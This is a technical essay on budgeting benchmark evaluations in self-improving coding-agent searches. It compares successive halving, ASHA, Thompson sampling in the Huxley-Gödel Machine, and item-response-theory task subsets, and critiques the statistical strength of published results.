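Suppose a search has 80 finished agents and wants to find a good one. Successive halving could proceed like this:

| Round | Agents | New tasks per agent | Total tasks per agent | Evaluation runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 10 | 10 | 800 |
| 2 | 40 | 10 | 20 | 400 |
| 3 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 400 |
| 4 | 10 | 40 | 80 | 400 |
| 5 | 5 | 80 | 160 | 400 |

The total is 2,400 runs, or about $14,000 at $5.83 a run. Testing all 80 agents on 160 tasks would take 12,800 runs and cost about $75,000. The Darwin Gödel Machine's main search used about 3,700 runs by the earlier reconstruction, mostly because it tested every agent that could still edit code on 50 more tasks.

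The standard version divides the budget equally between rounds and continues until one candidate is left. With n candidates and a budget of B runs, each candidate in a round with S survivors gets

⌊ B / (S × ⌈log₂ n⌉) ⌋

new tests, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and ⌈ ⌉ rounding up. For 80 agents and 2,400 runs, this gives seven rounds and only 4 tasks per agent in the first. The schedule in the table spends a third of its budget on the first round, where the scores are noisiest. There is some support for this in Shahrampour and Tarokh (2017), in *Nonlinear Sequential Accepts and Rejects for Identification of Top Arms*. They studied a related method that drops one candidate at a time, and found that it should test more in the early rounds when the weaker candidates are all about equally good. When only a few candidates are serious competitors, it should save more tests for the end.

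How good an agent would the 2,400 runs find? Suppose the agents' true success rates average 35% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and each agent attempts its own random tasks. The best of the 80 should then be about 12 points above average. It has a chance of nearly one in four of being in the worse half after 10 tasks, so the first round alone often eliminates it. The agents that remain are still good ones, as these estimates of the chosen agent's true rate show:

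| Method | Evaluation runs | Chosen agent's true lead over the average |
|---|---|---|
| 30 tasks for every agent | 2,400 | about 6 points |
| Successive halving | 2,400 | about 9 points |
| 160 tasks for every agent | 12,800 | just under 10 points |

Under these assumptions, successive halving gets most of the benefit of the large evaluation for less than a fifth of the runs.

### What the error bound guarantees

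Karnin and colleagues proved an upper limit on the chance that successive halving misses the best candidate. As Shahrampour and Tarokh restate it, with K candidates and T tests,

P(miss the best) ≤ 3 log₂K × exp( −T / (8 H₂ log₂K) ).

*An Anytime Algorithm for Good Arm Identification* (2023) uses the same expression and attributes it to Theorem 4.1 of the 2013 paper.

H₂ measures how hard the problem is. With the candidates ranked from best to worst, let Δᵢ be the gap between the true rates of the best and the i-th. H₂ is the largest value of i / Δᵢ² for i from 2 to K. It is large when many candidates are close to the best, or when even one is very close.

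If the two best agents differ by 5 points, H₂ is at least 2 / 0.05², or 800. With 80 agents and 2,400 runs, the exponent is at most 0.06 in size, and the bound is about 18. Since no probability can exceed 1, a bound of 18 is uninformative. The exponent reaches 1 in size only at about 40,000 runs, and the bound doesn't fall below 1 until about 119,000. Those 119,000 runs are three times the number needed to test all 80 agents on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and would cost nearly $700,000 at the original price.

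A gap of 5 points is also generous. In the example above, the two best agents would typically differ by only about 2 points.

The method may still work when the bound is uninformative. The proof has to cover every possible arrangement of candidates, and each step makes the bound somewhat looser. The bound also counts choosing any agent but the best as a complete failure, even if the chosen agent is only half a point worse.

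Zhao, Stephens and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Simple Regret*, analysed a more useful goal, which is to find a candidate within some distance ε of the best. They replace H₂ with

H₂(ε) = (1 / g(ε/2)) × max i / Δᵢ²,

where g(ε/2) is the number of candidates within ε/2 of the best, and the maximum covers only candidates more than ε behind. The difficulty therefore falls as the number of nearly equal top candidates rises, because the method only has to keep one of them.

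For example, suppose ten of the 80 agents are within 2.5 points of the top, the best two differ by half a point, and the other 70 are 10 points behind the best. H₂ is at least 80,000 for finding the best agent. For finding an agent within 5 points of the best, H₂(ε) is 80 / 0.1² divided by 10, or 800, which makes the task at least a hundred times easier by this measure.

With all its constants included, this newer bound is still too loose to guarantee anything at 2,400 runs. Zhao and colleagues also note that testing every candidate equally has a nearly optimal worst-case guarantee for the average shortfall from the best candidate. Worst-case theory is therefore not a strong reason to prefer halving in a search of this size. Calculations for typical sets of agents and experiments on real agents provide better reasons.

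### A test on recorded agents

*Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (Srinivasan and Menzies, 2026) tests successive halving on past results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public collection of agent evaluations. Its SWE-bench data consist of 34 agent entries that all attempted the same 48 tasks. Running every entry on every task would have cost $5,399.89, or about $3.31 per run.

In a replay of the evaluation, each of several methods started without any results, obtained them one at a time, and was charged the recorded cost of each. It then recommended an agent. The recommendation counted as a success if the agent cost no more than a set amount to run and a paired test could not distinguish its accuracy from that of the best agent within that limit.

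Successive halving reached an average success rate of 80% after spending $353.62, or 6.55% of the full cost. The other methods needed more:

| Method | Spending to reach 80% |
|---|---|
| Successive halving | $354 |
| Scoring agents by accuracy and cost, then testing the most promising | $379 |
| Choosing tasks of medium difficulty | $655 |
| Testing all agents on random tasks | $756 |
| Predicting good agents from their model, scaffold and prices | $942 |

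The small difference between the top two methods could be due to chance, but halving cost less than half as much as random tasks did. It was also the cheapest, or tied for cheapest, on the other six benchmarks.

At the average price, $354 buys about 107 evaluation runs, or three per agent. So few runs can be enough partly because the target is lenient. With 48 tasks, two agents must differ by at least six tasks, or 12.5 points, for the paired test to distinguish them, and the study's correction for multiple comparisons raises that minimum. One agent that scored 14.6 points below the leader still counted as indistinguishable from it.

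By a stricter measure, successive halving with 25% of the full budget chose agents that were on average 1.4 points less accurate than the best affordable agent. It found the best one only 60.5% of the time. This fits the argument that successive halving often misses the best candidate but usually finds one nearly as good, although "best" here means only the highest score on 48 tasks.

The main results assume that the evaluator knows each run's cost in advance, which is rarely true of agents. Srinivasan and Menzies therefore repeated the test with costs revealed only after each run. In this version, halving was cheapest on four of the seven benchmarks. With a 10% budget on SWE-bench, it overspent every time, but by only $3.04 on average out of about $540.

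Their version gives the surviving agents equal amounts of money instead of equal numbers of tasks. An expensive agent therefore attempts fewer tasks, and when the budget is small it can be eliminated before attempting any. That could be a problem in a self-improving search, where better agents tend to cost more per run.

They also tried stopping an evaluation early when further tests seemed unlikely to improve the choice. On SWE-bench with a 25% budget, this saved 16.1 percentage points of the full budget but reduced the success rate from 75.6% to 61.4%. Halving had already passed 80% on a much smaller budget, so this experiment probably used a different selection method. On benchmarks that barely separated the agents, stopping early hardly lowered the success rate, but only because almost any choice counted as a success.

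*Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations* (Dhasade, Kermarrec and colleagues, 2026) also applied successive halving to a fixed set of candidates. These were LoRA adapters, which are small add-ons that specialise a language model for particular tasks. Choosing among them this way took less than half the computation of testing every adapter fully.

In both studies, all the candidates existed before testing began. The leaderboard agents also used different language models, so they probably differed more from one another than the descendants of a single agent do. The results support successive halving for choosing among finished agents, including as a final selection step, but neither study tested whether it can guide a search.

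### Hyperband, ASHA and racing

Several later methods fix weaknesses of successive halving. Hyperband, which Lisha Li and colleagues published in 2018, deals with the choice between testing many candidates briefly and testing a few thoroughly. In the example above, a budget of 2,400 runs could start with 80 agents on 10 tasks each, 48 on 20, about 30 on 40, 20 on 80, or 15 on 160. Someone who does not know whether a 10-task score is informative cannot tell which start is best. Hyperband runs successive halving from each one and keeps the best result overall. This protects against a bad choice, but all five versions at 2,400 runs each would take 12,000 runs, almost as many as testing the original 80 agents on 160 tasks.

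Successive halving is also hard to use when the budget isn't fixed in advance, because its schedule depends on the total number of tests. Jamieson and Talwalkar suggest starting with a small budget and doubling it, reusing earlier results. *Best Agent Identification for General Game Playing* (2025) describes a version that repeatedly runs the smallest possible halving and combines the results, so the user can stop at any time.

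Ordinary halving can run many tests in parallel. Koyamada, Nishimori and Ishii (2024) proved in *A Batch Sequential Halving Algorithm without Performance Degradation* that a suitable parallel version makes the same choice as testing one candidate at a time, if there are enough batches. By their condition, 80 agents need at least 28 batches, so about 86 tests could run at once. Each batch still has to wait for its slowest run, and agent runs vary a lot in length.

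ASHA, the asynchronous successive halving algorithm, removes this wait. Liam Li and colleagues published it in 2020 for tuning models on many machines. Whenever a machine becomes free, ASHA looks for a candidate that ranks in the top half (or a smaller fraction) of those that have finished its current stage, and moves it to the next one. If no candidate qualifies, the machine starts testing a new one, so ASHA doesn't need the whole pool at the start.

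Racing methods test all remaining candidates on one task after another and drop a candidate once a statistical test shows it is clearly worse than the leaders. The comparisons are paired because the candidates attempt the same tasks. If the candidates are too similar to separate, a race can keep them all until the budget runs out, while successive halving always drops half.

The best-known racing program is irace, which researchers use to tune the settings of optimisation software. It runs a series of races, and after each one it generates new candidates similar to the survivors. This makes it the closest of these methods to an evolutionary search.

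### When candidates have parents

Successive halving begins with a complete pool of candidates, but in a self-improving search the 80th agent descends from earlier ones. The search must score those ancestors before deciding which to modify. It could create all 80 agents from the starting agent at once, but then no improvement could build on another.

One compromise is to work in generations, as irace does. Five generations of 16 agents, each halved from 16 down to one by the same schedule, also use 2,400 runs. But a lineage could have at most five modifications, compared with up to 80 when agents are produced one at a time. If only the winner of each generation had children, the search would also be greedy, and the greedy version of the Darwin Gödel Machine did worse than the normal one.

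Successive halving also suits this kind of search poorly because it treats a dropped candidate as worthless. A dropped agent may still have useful descendants, as some low-scoring agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive did. A search can avoid losing such agents by pausing their tests but still letting them become parents.

*On conditional versus marginal bias in multi-armed bandits* (2020) proves that under successive halving, the measured scores of candidates that do not win are too low on average. For example, if an agent with a true success rate of 35% is dropped for solving three or fewer of its first 10 tasks, its score will average about 23%. With that score, the agent would get about a third of the weight it should have in the Darwin Gödel Machine's formula for choosing parents. Pulling the scores of little-tested agents towards the archive's average would correct part of the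 error.

The search also needs a rule for deciding which new agents get more tests. The simplest is a fixed threshold, such as the 40% gate on Polyglot. The search can apply it as soon as an agent finishes its first tasks, without waiting for other agents. But the designer has to guess a suitable threshold before the search begins, and it can be too strict for early agents and too easy for late ones.

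Promoting agents by rank, such as testing only the top two in the archive further, sets a standard that rises as the agents improve. It also limits spending on large tests. However, early agents face little competition, and two agents with lucky scores can block better ones from promotion until further tests bring those scores down.

Asynchronous halving promotes a share of the agents instead of a fixed number. It can also promote an agent that it passed over earlier. An agent that ranks 12th out of 20 misses the top half, but if seven of the next ten agents do worse, it will rank 15th out of 30 and qualify. With a fixed threshold, an agent that misses once cannot qualify later.

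ASHA's weakness is that it ranks new agents against all the old ones. Its usual candidates are random settings, so later ones are no better on average than earlier ones, but in a successful agent search, later agents tend to be better. In the extreme case, every new agent scores higher than all the previous ones. Every agent after the first then qualifies for stage two as soon as it finishes stage one, and almost all go on to complete the later stages. With the schedule from the earlier example, 80 agents would use 12,310 runs, hardly fewer than the 12,800 needed to test them all on 160 tasks.

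Ranking each agent only against recent ones would reduce this problem. Suppose the average true rate rises steadily from 20% to 45% during a search of 80 agents, and agents produced at about the same time differ by a standard deviation of 5 points. After 10 tasks, a typical agent near the end of the search has almost an 80% chance of ranking in the top half of all agents so far, but a little under a 60% chance of ranking in the top half of the 20 most recent. Another option is to set a separate limit on the number of large tests.

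This modified form of asynchronous halving looks like the best fit of the three because it needs neither a complete pool nor a fixed target score. However, the case for it rests on calculation, since none of the agent searches described so far uses it. A fair experiment would run the same search several times with each rule, give every search the same evaluation budget, and compare the final agents on held-out tasks. It would also have to use the same rule for choosing parents throughout, because otherwise a better result could come from choosing different ancestors rather than from allocating tests better.

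## What changes when tests are assigned one task at a time?

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang and colleagues score each new agent immediately, in batches of tasks with fixed gates between them, so an agent that fails its first nine tasks still attempts the tenth. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) doesn't use batches. At each step, it either creates a new agent or gives one existing agent one more task. An agent that keeps failing soon stops getting tasks, and older agents with better results get them instead.

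### When to create an agent

If the search has made N evaluation runs and the archive holds A agents, including the starting agent, the system creates another agent whenever

N^0.6 ≥ A.

Otherwise it runs a test. The rule comes from UCB-Air, a 2008 method for a slot-machine problem with an unlimited supply of machines, where the player repeatedly chooses between trying a new machine and learning more about those already tried.

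| Evaluation runs | New agents | Average runs per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 24 | 8 |
| 800 | 55 | 14 or 15 |
| 8,000 | 220 | 36 |

The Huxley-Gödel Machine adds new agents quickly at first and then more slowly. The tenth arrives after about 46 runs and the eleventh about eight runs later, but by the fiftieth, new agents are about 23 runs apart. If every agent had to attempt 60 tasks, 800 runs would cover only 13 agents. The Huxley-Gödel Machine tries about four times as many modifications in the same number of runs, but collects much less evidence about a typical agent.

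### Which agent to test next

The system chooses the agent to test by Thompson sampling, a method that William Thompson proposed in 1933. For each agent it keeps a Beta distribution, a curve over the possible success rates from 0 to 1 that is highest where the agent's results make the rate most plausible. After s successes and f failures, the curve is

Beta(1 + s, 1 + f),

with a mean of (1 + s) / (2 + s + f). For an untested agent the curve is flat, so every success rate is equally plausible. The system draws a random number from each agent's curve and tests the agent with the highest draw.

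Suppose one agent has solved four of 10 tasks. An agent that has failed all nine of its tasks will get a higher draw than the first agent about 2% of the time. An untested agent will do so 58% of the time, because its success rate could still be anything. Tests therefore go to agents that have done well and to agents that have had few tests.

The system also narrows the curves as the budget runs out, so late tests go mostly to the leading agents. It multiplies both parameters of each Beta distribution by B/b, where B is the total budget and b is what remains. When a tenth of the budget is left, the agent with four successes in 10 has Beta(50, 70) instead of Beta(5, 7), and the standard deviation of its draws falls from 13.7 percentage points to 4.5.

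The drawback is that the system can give up on a good agent very early. An agent that can solve half of all tasks has a one-in-eight chance of failing its first three. If it does, it gets a higher draw than the agent with four successes in 10 only 15% of the time, and it usually competes with dozens of others. With a fixed first stage of 10 tasks, it would have had seven more attempts. Thompson sampling never rules the agent out completely, but the agent is less likely to recover as the search goes on because the curves narrow.

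### Which agent to modify

The system chooses parents with the same kind of draw, but pools each agent's results with those of all its descendants. Biologists call an ancestor and all its descendants a clade. Wang and colleagues take the term from Julian Huxley and named the system after him.

For example, suppose agent A solved 5 of 15 tasks, and its two children solved 9 of 15 and 12 of 20. A's clade solved 26 of 50 in total, or 52%. Agent B solved 8 of 15, but its two children solved only 3 of 15 each, so its clade solved 14 of 45, or 31%. Although B's own score is higher, the system would choose A over B in about 98% of draws.

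Pooling results across a clade reduces the effect of lucky scores. If B's eight successes were partly luck, its children's results soon outweigh them, whereas in the Darwin Gödel Machine B would keep its inflated score. The pooled rate also gives more weight to the better agents in a clade, because they receive more of the tests.

Wang and colleagues give a theoretical reason for looking at clades. They define an agent's "clade-metaproductivity" as the expected ability of whichever member of its clade the search would finally choose. They prove that a search that knew this quantity exactly could make the same decisions as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, assuming among other things that proofs use no resources and every modification uses the same amount. But the system they built uses a clade's pooled success rate, which measures performance on past tests rather than the ability of the best agent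 the clade will eventually contain, so the proof guarantees nothing about that system.

### Choosing the final agent

When the budget is spent, the system must compare agents that have taken very different numbers of tests. It chooses the agent whose Beta distribution has the highest first percentile, the success rate that the agent's true rate has a 99% probability of exceeding under that distribution.

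| Results | Success rate | First percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 0.43 |
| 40 of 60 | 67% | 0.52 |
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 0.53 |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 0.66 |

The rule prefers 40 successes in 60 tasks to eight in 10, even though the second success rate is higher. It only partly corrects for small samples, though, since nine in 10 would narrowly beat 40 in 60. Thompson sampling gives some further protection, because an agent with nine successes in 10 will usually get a high draw and have to attempt more tasks before the search ends. The main danger is from agents that the system creates near the end of the search.

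### Easy tasks and early results

The Huxley-Gödel Machine picks tasks at random. Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada (2026), in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, object that some agents score well by chance because they get easier tasks. Random selection also makes paired comparisons nearly impossible, because agents attempt few of the same tasks. Two agents that have each attempted 15 of 60 tasks share only about four on average, and two that have each attempted 36 of 500 share two or three.

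Fu and colleagues' system returns to a fixed set, using four tasks as a first check and then the same 50 for every agent. But a search could still assign tests one at a time without choosing them at random for each agent. It could give every agent the tasks in the same shuffled order and stop at different points. An agent with 15 results and one with 40 would then share 15 tasks on which the system could compare them.

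Running tests in parallel adds a bias that Wang and colleagues noticed themselves. Agents usually finish easy tasks sooner than hard ones, so early results overstate their success rates. Suppose an agent starts ten tasks at once, solves five of them in ten minutes each and fails the other five after an hour. For 50 minutes its record is five out of five, which helps it get more tests and become a parent. In their experiments, many agents solved all of the first ten tasks they completed before their success rates dropped quickly. The bias had almost disappeared after 50 results, but an average agent gets only 14 or 15 results in a search with 800 runs.

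### Results with 800 runs

Wang and colleagues compared their system with the Darwin Gödel Machine and with SICA, the Self-Improving Coding Agent that Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison published in 2025. SICA tests every new agent on the whole set of tasks and always modifies the best agent so far. On SWE-bench, GPT-5 modified the agents and the cheaper GPT-5 mini attempted the tasks. On Polyglot, a large Qwen model modified the agents and a small one attempted the tasks. Each search had a budget of 800 evaluation runs.

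| Search | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | | 20.3% | |
| SICA | 50.0% | broke down | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

On SWE-bench, the scores of 56.7% and 53.3% correspond to 34 and 32 of 60 tasks. Chance could easily explain a gap of two tasks, since each score has a standard error of more than 6 points. If the two agents disagreed on one task in five, the standard error of the gap would be about three and a half tasks. The Polyglot percentages match whole numbers of tasks out of 59 but not out of the full 225, so the lead there also seems to be two tasks, 18 against 16. The Huxley-Gödel Machine came first on both benchmarks, which is mildly encouraging, but the table has only one result for each method on each benchmark.

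SICA's SWE-bench result is not a fair comparison because its search got stuck with more than half of its budget unused. After 360 runs, its prompts repeatedly became too long for the model.

The difference in computing time is much larger. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used 2.4 times fewer CPU-hours than the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench and almost seven times fewer on Polyglot. Both had the same budget of 800 runs, so the saving did not come from running fewer tests. Much of it probably came from parallel execution. Like ASHA, the Huxley-Gödel Machine gives each processor another step as soon as it finishes the last. In their own system, Fu and colleagues found over five runs that most of the speed-up came from running edits and tests asynchronously. A search with fixed gates could also run them this way.

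The experiment also changed several things at once: the Huxley-Gödel Machine differs from the other systems in how it assigns tests, when it creates agents, how it chooses parents and how it picks the winner (Wang and colleagues picked the other systems' winners by raw success rate). It also got more modifications for the same number of test runs. Separating these effects would require a version that assigns tests one at a time but chooses parents as the Darwin Gödel Machine does, and another with fixed gates and pooled results.

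### Results with 8,000 runs

A larger search gives better evidence that the system can find real improvements. It used all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks and 8,000 runs, and started from an even simpler agent with only a shell tool. The score with GPT-5 mini rose from 53.2% to 61.4%, or from 266 tasks to 307. If the first and last agents had different results on one task in five, the gain would be about four standard errors. Some of the gain may still be due to the winner's curse, because the search chose the final agent from roughly 220 agents based on their results on the same tasks.

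Wang and colleagues then tested the agent on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task selection from the original SWE-bench. Of these tasks, 93 are also in SWE-bench Verified, so 207 were new to the search. On those 207, the score rose from 34.8% (72 tasks) to 40.1% (83 tasks). Assuming the same rate of disagreement, the gain is about 1.7 standard errors, so it is probably real but could be much smaller or larger than 5 points.

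The paper also describes the agent as matching human-designed ones. With GPT-5 mini, it solved 40.1% of the new tasks, while SWE-agent, a well-known human-designed agent, solved 39.6%, a difference of one task. This supports the claim that the agent roughly equals one strong human design, but not that it is better. With GPT-5, the agent solved 57.3% of all 300 tasks, just above the 56.7% of the leaderboard's best checked entry. However, that entry used a different model, Claude 4 Sonnet.

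All the experiments, including those with the rival systems, cost about $5,000. This is less than a quarter of the cost of the original Darwin Gödel Machine search, but the models were also cheaper. In Ren and colleagues' reruns, which used the same model for both systems, the saving was smaller, at about a third.

### Does a score predict the descendants' scores?

Wang and colleagues argue that benchmark scores are poor guides to which agents are worth modifying. To test this, they used finished searches to find the highest success rate among the descendants of each agent that had any. They then correlated this rate with the number each system uses to choose parents, which is the agent's own score in SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine, and the clade's pooled success rate in the Huxley-Gödel Machine. They calculated the pooled rate without the agent's own results or the branch containing the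 best descendant, so that it would not include the result it was meant to predict.

| Estimate | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| SICA | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |

The weighted figures give more weight to agents whose estimates are based on more tests. On SWE-bench, the gap between the Huxley-Gödel and Darwin Gödel Machines is 0.49 with weighting but only 0.11 without it.

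An agent's own score seems to be a weak predictor of how good its descendants will be, but this may be partly due to measurement noise. If agents' true success rates have a standard deviation of 5 points and a 60-task score has a standard error of 6.3 points, the score's correlation with true ability is only about 0.62. Even if ability perfectly determined how good an agent's descendants could be, the measured correlation would be no higher than 0.62. Low correlations therefore don't prove that good coders are bad at producing good descendants.

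The higher figures for pooled results are also hard to interpret. Each row comes from a different search with different agents. The Huxley-Gödel Machine gives more children to clades with high pooled rates, and an agent with more descendants has more chances of a high best score, so the search can help create the correlation. That best score may also come from a descendant that got lucky on a few tests. The samples are small too. With 800 runs, SICA could test only 13 agents on all 60 tasks, and even with 20 agents, a correlation of 0.4 would have a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 0.7.

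A cleaner experiment would give each agent in a set the same number of children, test all the children equally, and see whether the parents' own scores or some of the children's results better predicted the remaining children's results. The published correlations are a reason to run this experiment, but only the final agents' scores can show whether the Huxley-Gödel Machine finds better final agents.

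### How two later systems use these rules

The Mendel Gödel Machine keeps the rules for creating agents, choosing parents and choosing which agent to test. Liu and colleagues report 200 evaluation runs and 24 new agents, exactly what an exponent of 0.6 allows. They change the rule for choosing tasks, giving extra weight to tasks that at least one agent has already failed. This makes it more likely that agents from different lineages have attempted the same task, which the system needs for one agent to learn from another's attempt. But it probably makes scores less comparable, because the list of failed tasks grows during the search and later agents tend to get harder tasks. A new agent can therefore score lower than its parent without being worse.

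With 200 runs each, the Mendel Gödel Machine's final agent solved 47 of the 60 SWE-bench tasks (78.3%) and the Huxley-Gödel Machine's solved 44 (73.3%). The gap on Polyglot was much larger, at 93.2% against 77.9%. Both systems divide their runs between agents in the same way, so the comparison does not test the allocation rules, and Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement to better modifications. The results do show that about eight runs per agent can be enough to find a large gain, since the Huxley-Gödel Machine's agent improved from 50.8% to 77.9% on Polyglot. That gain did not carry over to SWE-bench Pro, where the final agent scored 13.3% and the starting agent 16.7%.

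The Red Queen Gödel Machine keeps the same basic rules in most of its searches but has to balance several kinds of work. After Thompson sampling has picked an agent, Iacob and colleagues test it in whichever role it has done least, such as writing code or reviewing it, and on the least-tested kind of task within that role. This stops an agent's score from resting mainly on its easiest job, although the individual tasks can still differ in difficulty. (The simplified code in a blog post by Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues picks the agent to test by its clade's results, but the algorithm in the paper uses the agent's own.)

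When the system replaces one of its graders, it deletes the results that depended on the old grader. The affected agents' curves become wider again, and the search retests old agents only when it returns to them. For the final choice, the system considers only agents with at least five results and compares their fifth percentiles, which is less cautious than using the first. An agent with five successes in five tests has a fifth percentile of 0.61, so it would be chosen over one with 40 successes in 60, whose fifth percentile is 0.56.

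The searches on DeepSWE depart furthest from the original allocation. Iacob and colleagues set the exponent to 2/3 for the first 600 runs and to 1/2 after that. An exponent of 2/3 allows about 72 agents by run 600, with an average of eight runs each. When the exponent drops to 1/2, the archive is already larger than the rule allows, so the system creates no more agents until about run 5,200, when the average reaches 72 runs per agent. The final archives held 82 agents in the main search and 73 in the comparison search, which is consistent with this calculation. The change of exponent therefore replaces a continuous mixture of creating and testing agents with a short phase of rapid creation followed by a long phase of testing.

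## Can fewer tasks, partial runs or cheaper judges replace the full benchmark?

Gates, halving and Thompson sampling all determine how many evaluation runs an agent gets. A search can also save money on the runs themselves by choosing more informative tasks, stopping a run once the result looks certain, or having a cheaper model do the work or judge it.

### Item response theory

Exam designers have long had to measure ability with few questions. One of their main tools is item response theory, a family of models that give each question a difficulty and each test-taker an ability. In the simplest of them, the Rasch model, an agent with ability θ solves a task of difficulty β with probability

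p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β))).

The chance is 50% when ability equals difficulty. Here are the chances for two agents on three kinds of task:

| Task | Difficulty | Agent A (ability 0) | Agent B (ability 0.5) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −2 | 88% | 92% | 4 points |
| Medium | 0 | 50% | 62% | 12 points |
| Hard | 2 | 12% | 18% | 6 points |

The medium task separates the agents best. Fisher information, p(1 − p), measures how much we learn about an agent's ability from one result, where p is the agent's chance of solving the task. For agent A, it is 0.25 on the medium task and about 0.105 on each of the others, so one medium task gives about as much information as 2.4 easy or hard ones.

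The model can also estimate the full score from a few results. Suppose a third agent solves six of ten medium tasks, which suggests an ability of about 0.4. An agent with that ability would solve about 92% of the easy tasks and 17% of the hard ones. If the benchmark has equal numbers of each kind, the predicted score is 56%, rather than the 60% the agent scored on the medium tasks.

Task difficulties have to be estimated from earlier agents' results on the same tasks. The Rasch model also assumes that the same tasks are hard for every agent, which is false if a new tool helps an agent with only one kind of task. More elaborate versions give each agent several abilities and let each task depend on some more than others.

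### Which tasks to keep

The simplest approach is to keep only tasks of medium difficulty. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) tested this on eight benchmarks, with 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations. Keeping only the tasks solved in 30% to 70% of past attempts reduced the number of tasks by 44% to 70% and largely preserved the ranking of the agents. When the scaffold changed, predictions of the agents' scores became less accurate, but predictions of their ranking remained accurate.

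A search that uses fixed thresholds needs the scores as well as the ranking. Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating More with Less*, measured how far a subset's score falls from the full one. They compared 14 ways of choosing tasks, plus a version of Ndzomga's method, on ten benchmark settings with published results for 12 to 101 agents each. Most of the 14 use only the tasks' text and labels, so they need no past results. These are the median errors on SWE-bench Verified, in points:

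| Tasks chosen | 50 tasks (10%) | 100 tasks (20%) | 250 tasks (50%) | Cost of 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 5.0 | 3.3 | 1.6 | $45 |
| Spread over categories such as project and length | 3.2 | 1.8 | 2.8 | $47 |
| Each as unlike the earlier choices as possible | 3.5 | 2.1 | 1.3 | $46 |
| Closest to a 50% success rate for other agents | 16.3 | 12.6 | 3.8 | $63 |
| Hardest on several counts, as judged by a language model | 30.8 | 25.8 | 11.2 | $80 |

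Running all 500 tasks cost about $225. Medium tasks gave poor estimates because they were harder than average for these agents, which typically failed 40 of the 100 medium tasks but only 27 of 100 random ones. The medium tasks also cost 40% more to run. A search that screened agents on medium tasks would have to reset any fixed threshold, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine's 40% gate. It would also need new tasks over time, since a task that early agents solve half the time may be easy for later ones.

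Spreading the choice over categories had the lowest median error on five of the ten benchmarks, but the evidence that it beats random choice is weaker than the statistically significant advantage Asgari and colleagues report would suggest. The method always picks the same tasks on a given benchmark, so each result depends on one set of tasks, while the figure for random choice is an average over 100 sets. It beat that average on seven of the ten benchmarks, but a single random set would do so a bit more than half the time, because a few very bad sets pull the average error up. The significance test also treats every pairing of an agent with a benchmark as separate evidence, although all the agents on a benchmark share the same chosen tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the error grew when the budget rose from 100 tasks to 250, so the 1.8-point error at 100 tasks may have been partly luck.

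Choosing tasks at random is therefore hard to beat for a search, provided that every candidate gets the same tasks. It would at least have avoided the Darwin Gödel Machine's restriction to three projects.

A search could use hard tasks to find ideas for improving agents, and a separate random set to score candidates. Among the 100 tasks that the language model judged hardest, agents typically failed 53, almost twice as many as among 100 random tasks. The Darwin Gödel Machine proposes changes by reading the logs of failed attempts, so a set of hard tasks would give it more logs to read. Judging all 500 tasks cost about $8, and the judgements can be reused for every later agent.

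### One agent over 52 days

She and Lin (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, come closer to the situation inside a search. They studied an agent that answers questions about data and whose developers kept changing its models, prompts and tools. Its benchmark has 519 questions and takes about three hours to run. From 574 recorded runs over 52 days, they used the earlier half to choose questions and fit models, and the later half to test four methods:

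- **Random sampling** asks a random set of questions.
- **Caching** skips questions whose results rarely changed over the past week and fills in the usual result.
- **A fixed subset** sorts the questions by Rasch difficulty, divides them into equal groups and takes the middle question from each.
- **Adaptive testing** re-estimates the agent's ability after every answer, then asks the question with the most Fisher information.

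The table gives the average error in points and the rank correlation with the complete runs. The correlation is 1 when the two orders are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

| Method | Error, about 100 questions | Error, about 200 questions | Rank correlation, about 100 | Rank correlation, about 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 2.9 | 1.8 | 0.911 | 0.957 |
| Caching | 7.4 | 4.6 | 0.904 | 0.963 |
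| Fixed subset | 2.7 | 1.4 | 0.930 | 0.972 |
| Adaptive testing | 2.9 | 1.4 | 0.923 | 0.972 |

An adaptive test that allowed for several abilities did better, with errors of 2.0 and 1.0 points. With 100 questions, the one-ability version was no more accurate than random sampling, so even versions of a single agent seem to differ in more than overall strength.

These savings are useful but not large. A fixed subset of 200 questions was about as accurate as 250 random ones. With 100 questions, the fixed subset ranked roughly 88.5% of pairs of runs correctly, compared with 87.6% for random sampling. She and Lin also compare each estimate with a single complete run, which is itself slightly noisy. The standard error of a 519-question score can be as high as 2.2 points, so an error of 1.0 or 1.4 points may be no larger than the difference between two complete runs of the same version.

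Caching made scores inaccurate but still produced good rankings. If a question passes three times in four, counting it as a pass every time inflates the scores of all versions tested that day by the same amount. A search that only compares candidates with one another can tolerate this error.

She and Lin deployed the fixed subset, although the best adaptive test was more accurate. The questions in a fixed subset can run in parallel, and every version answers the same ones. Both advantages matter in an agent search, because an adaptive test must wait for each run to finish before choosing the next task, and it gives different candidates different tasks, which weakens paired comparisons.

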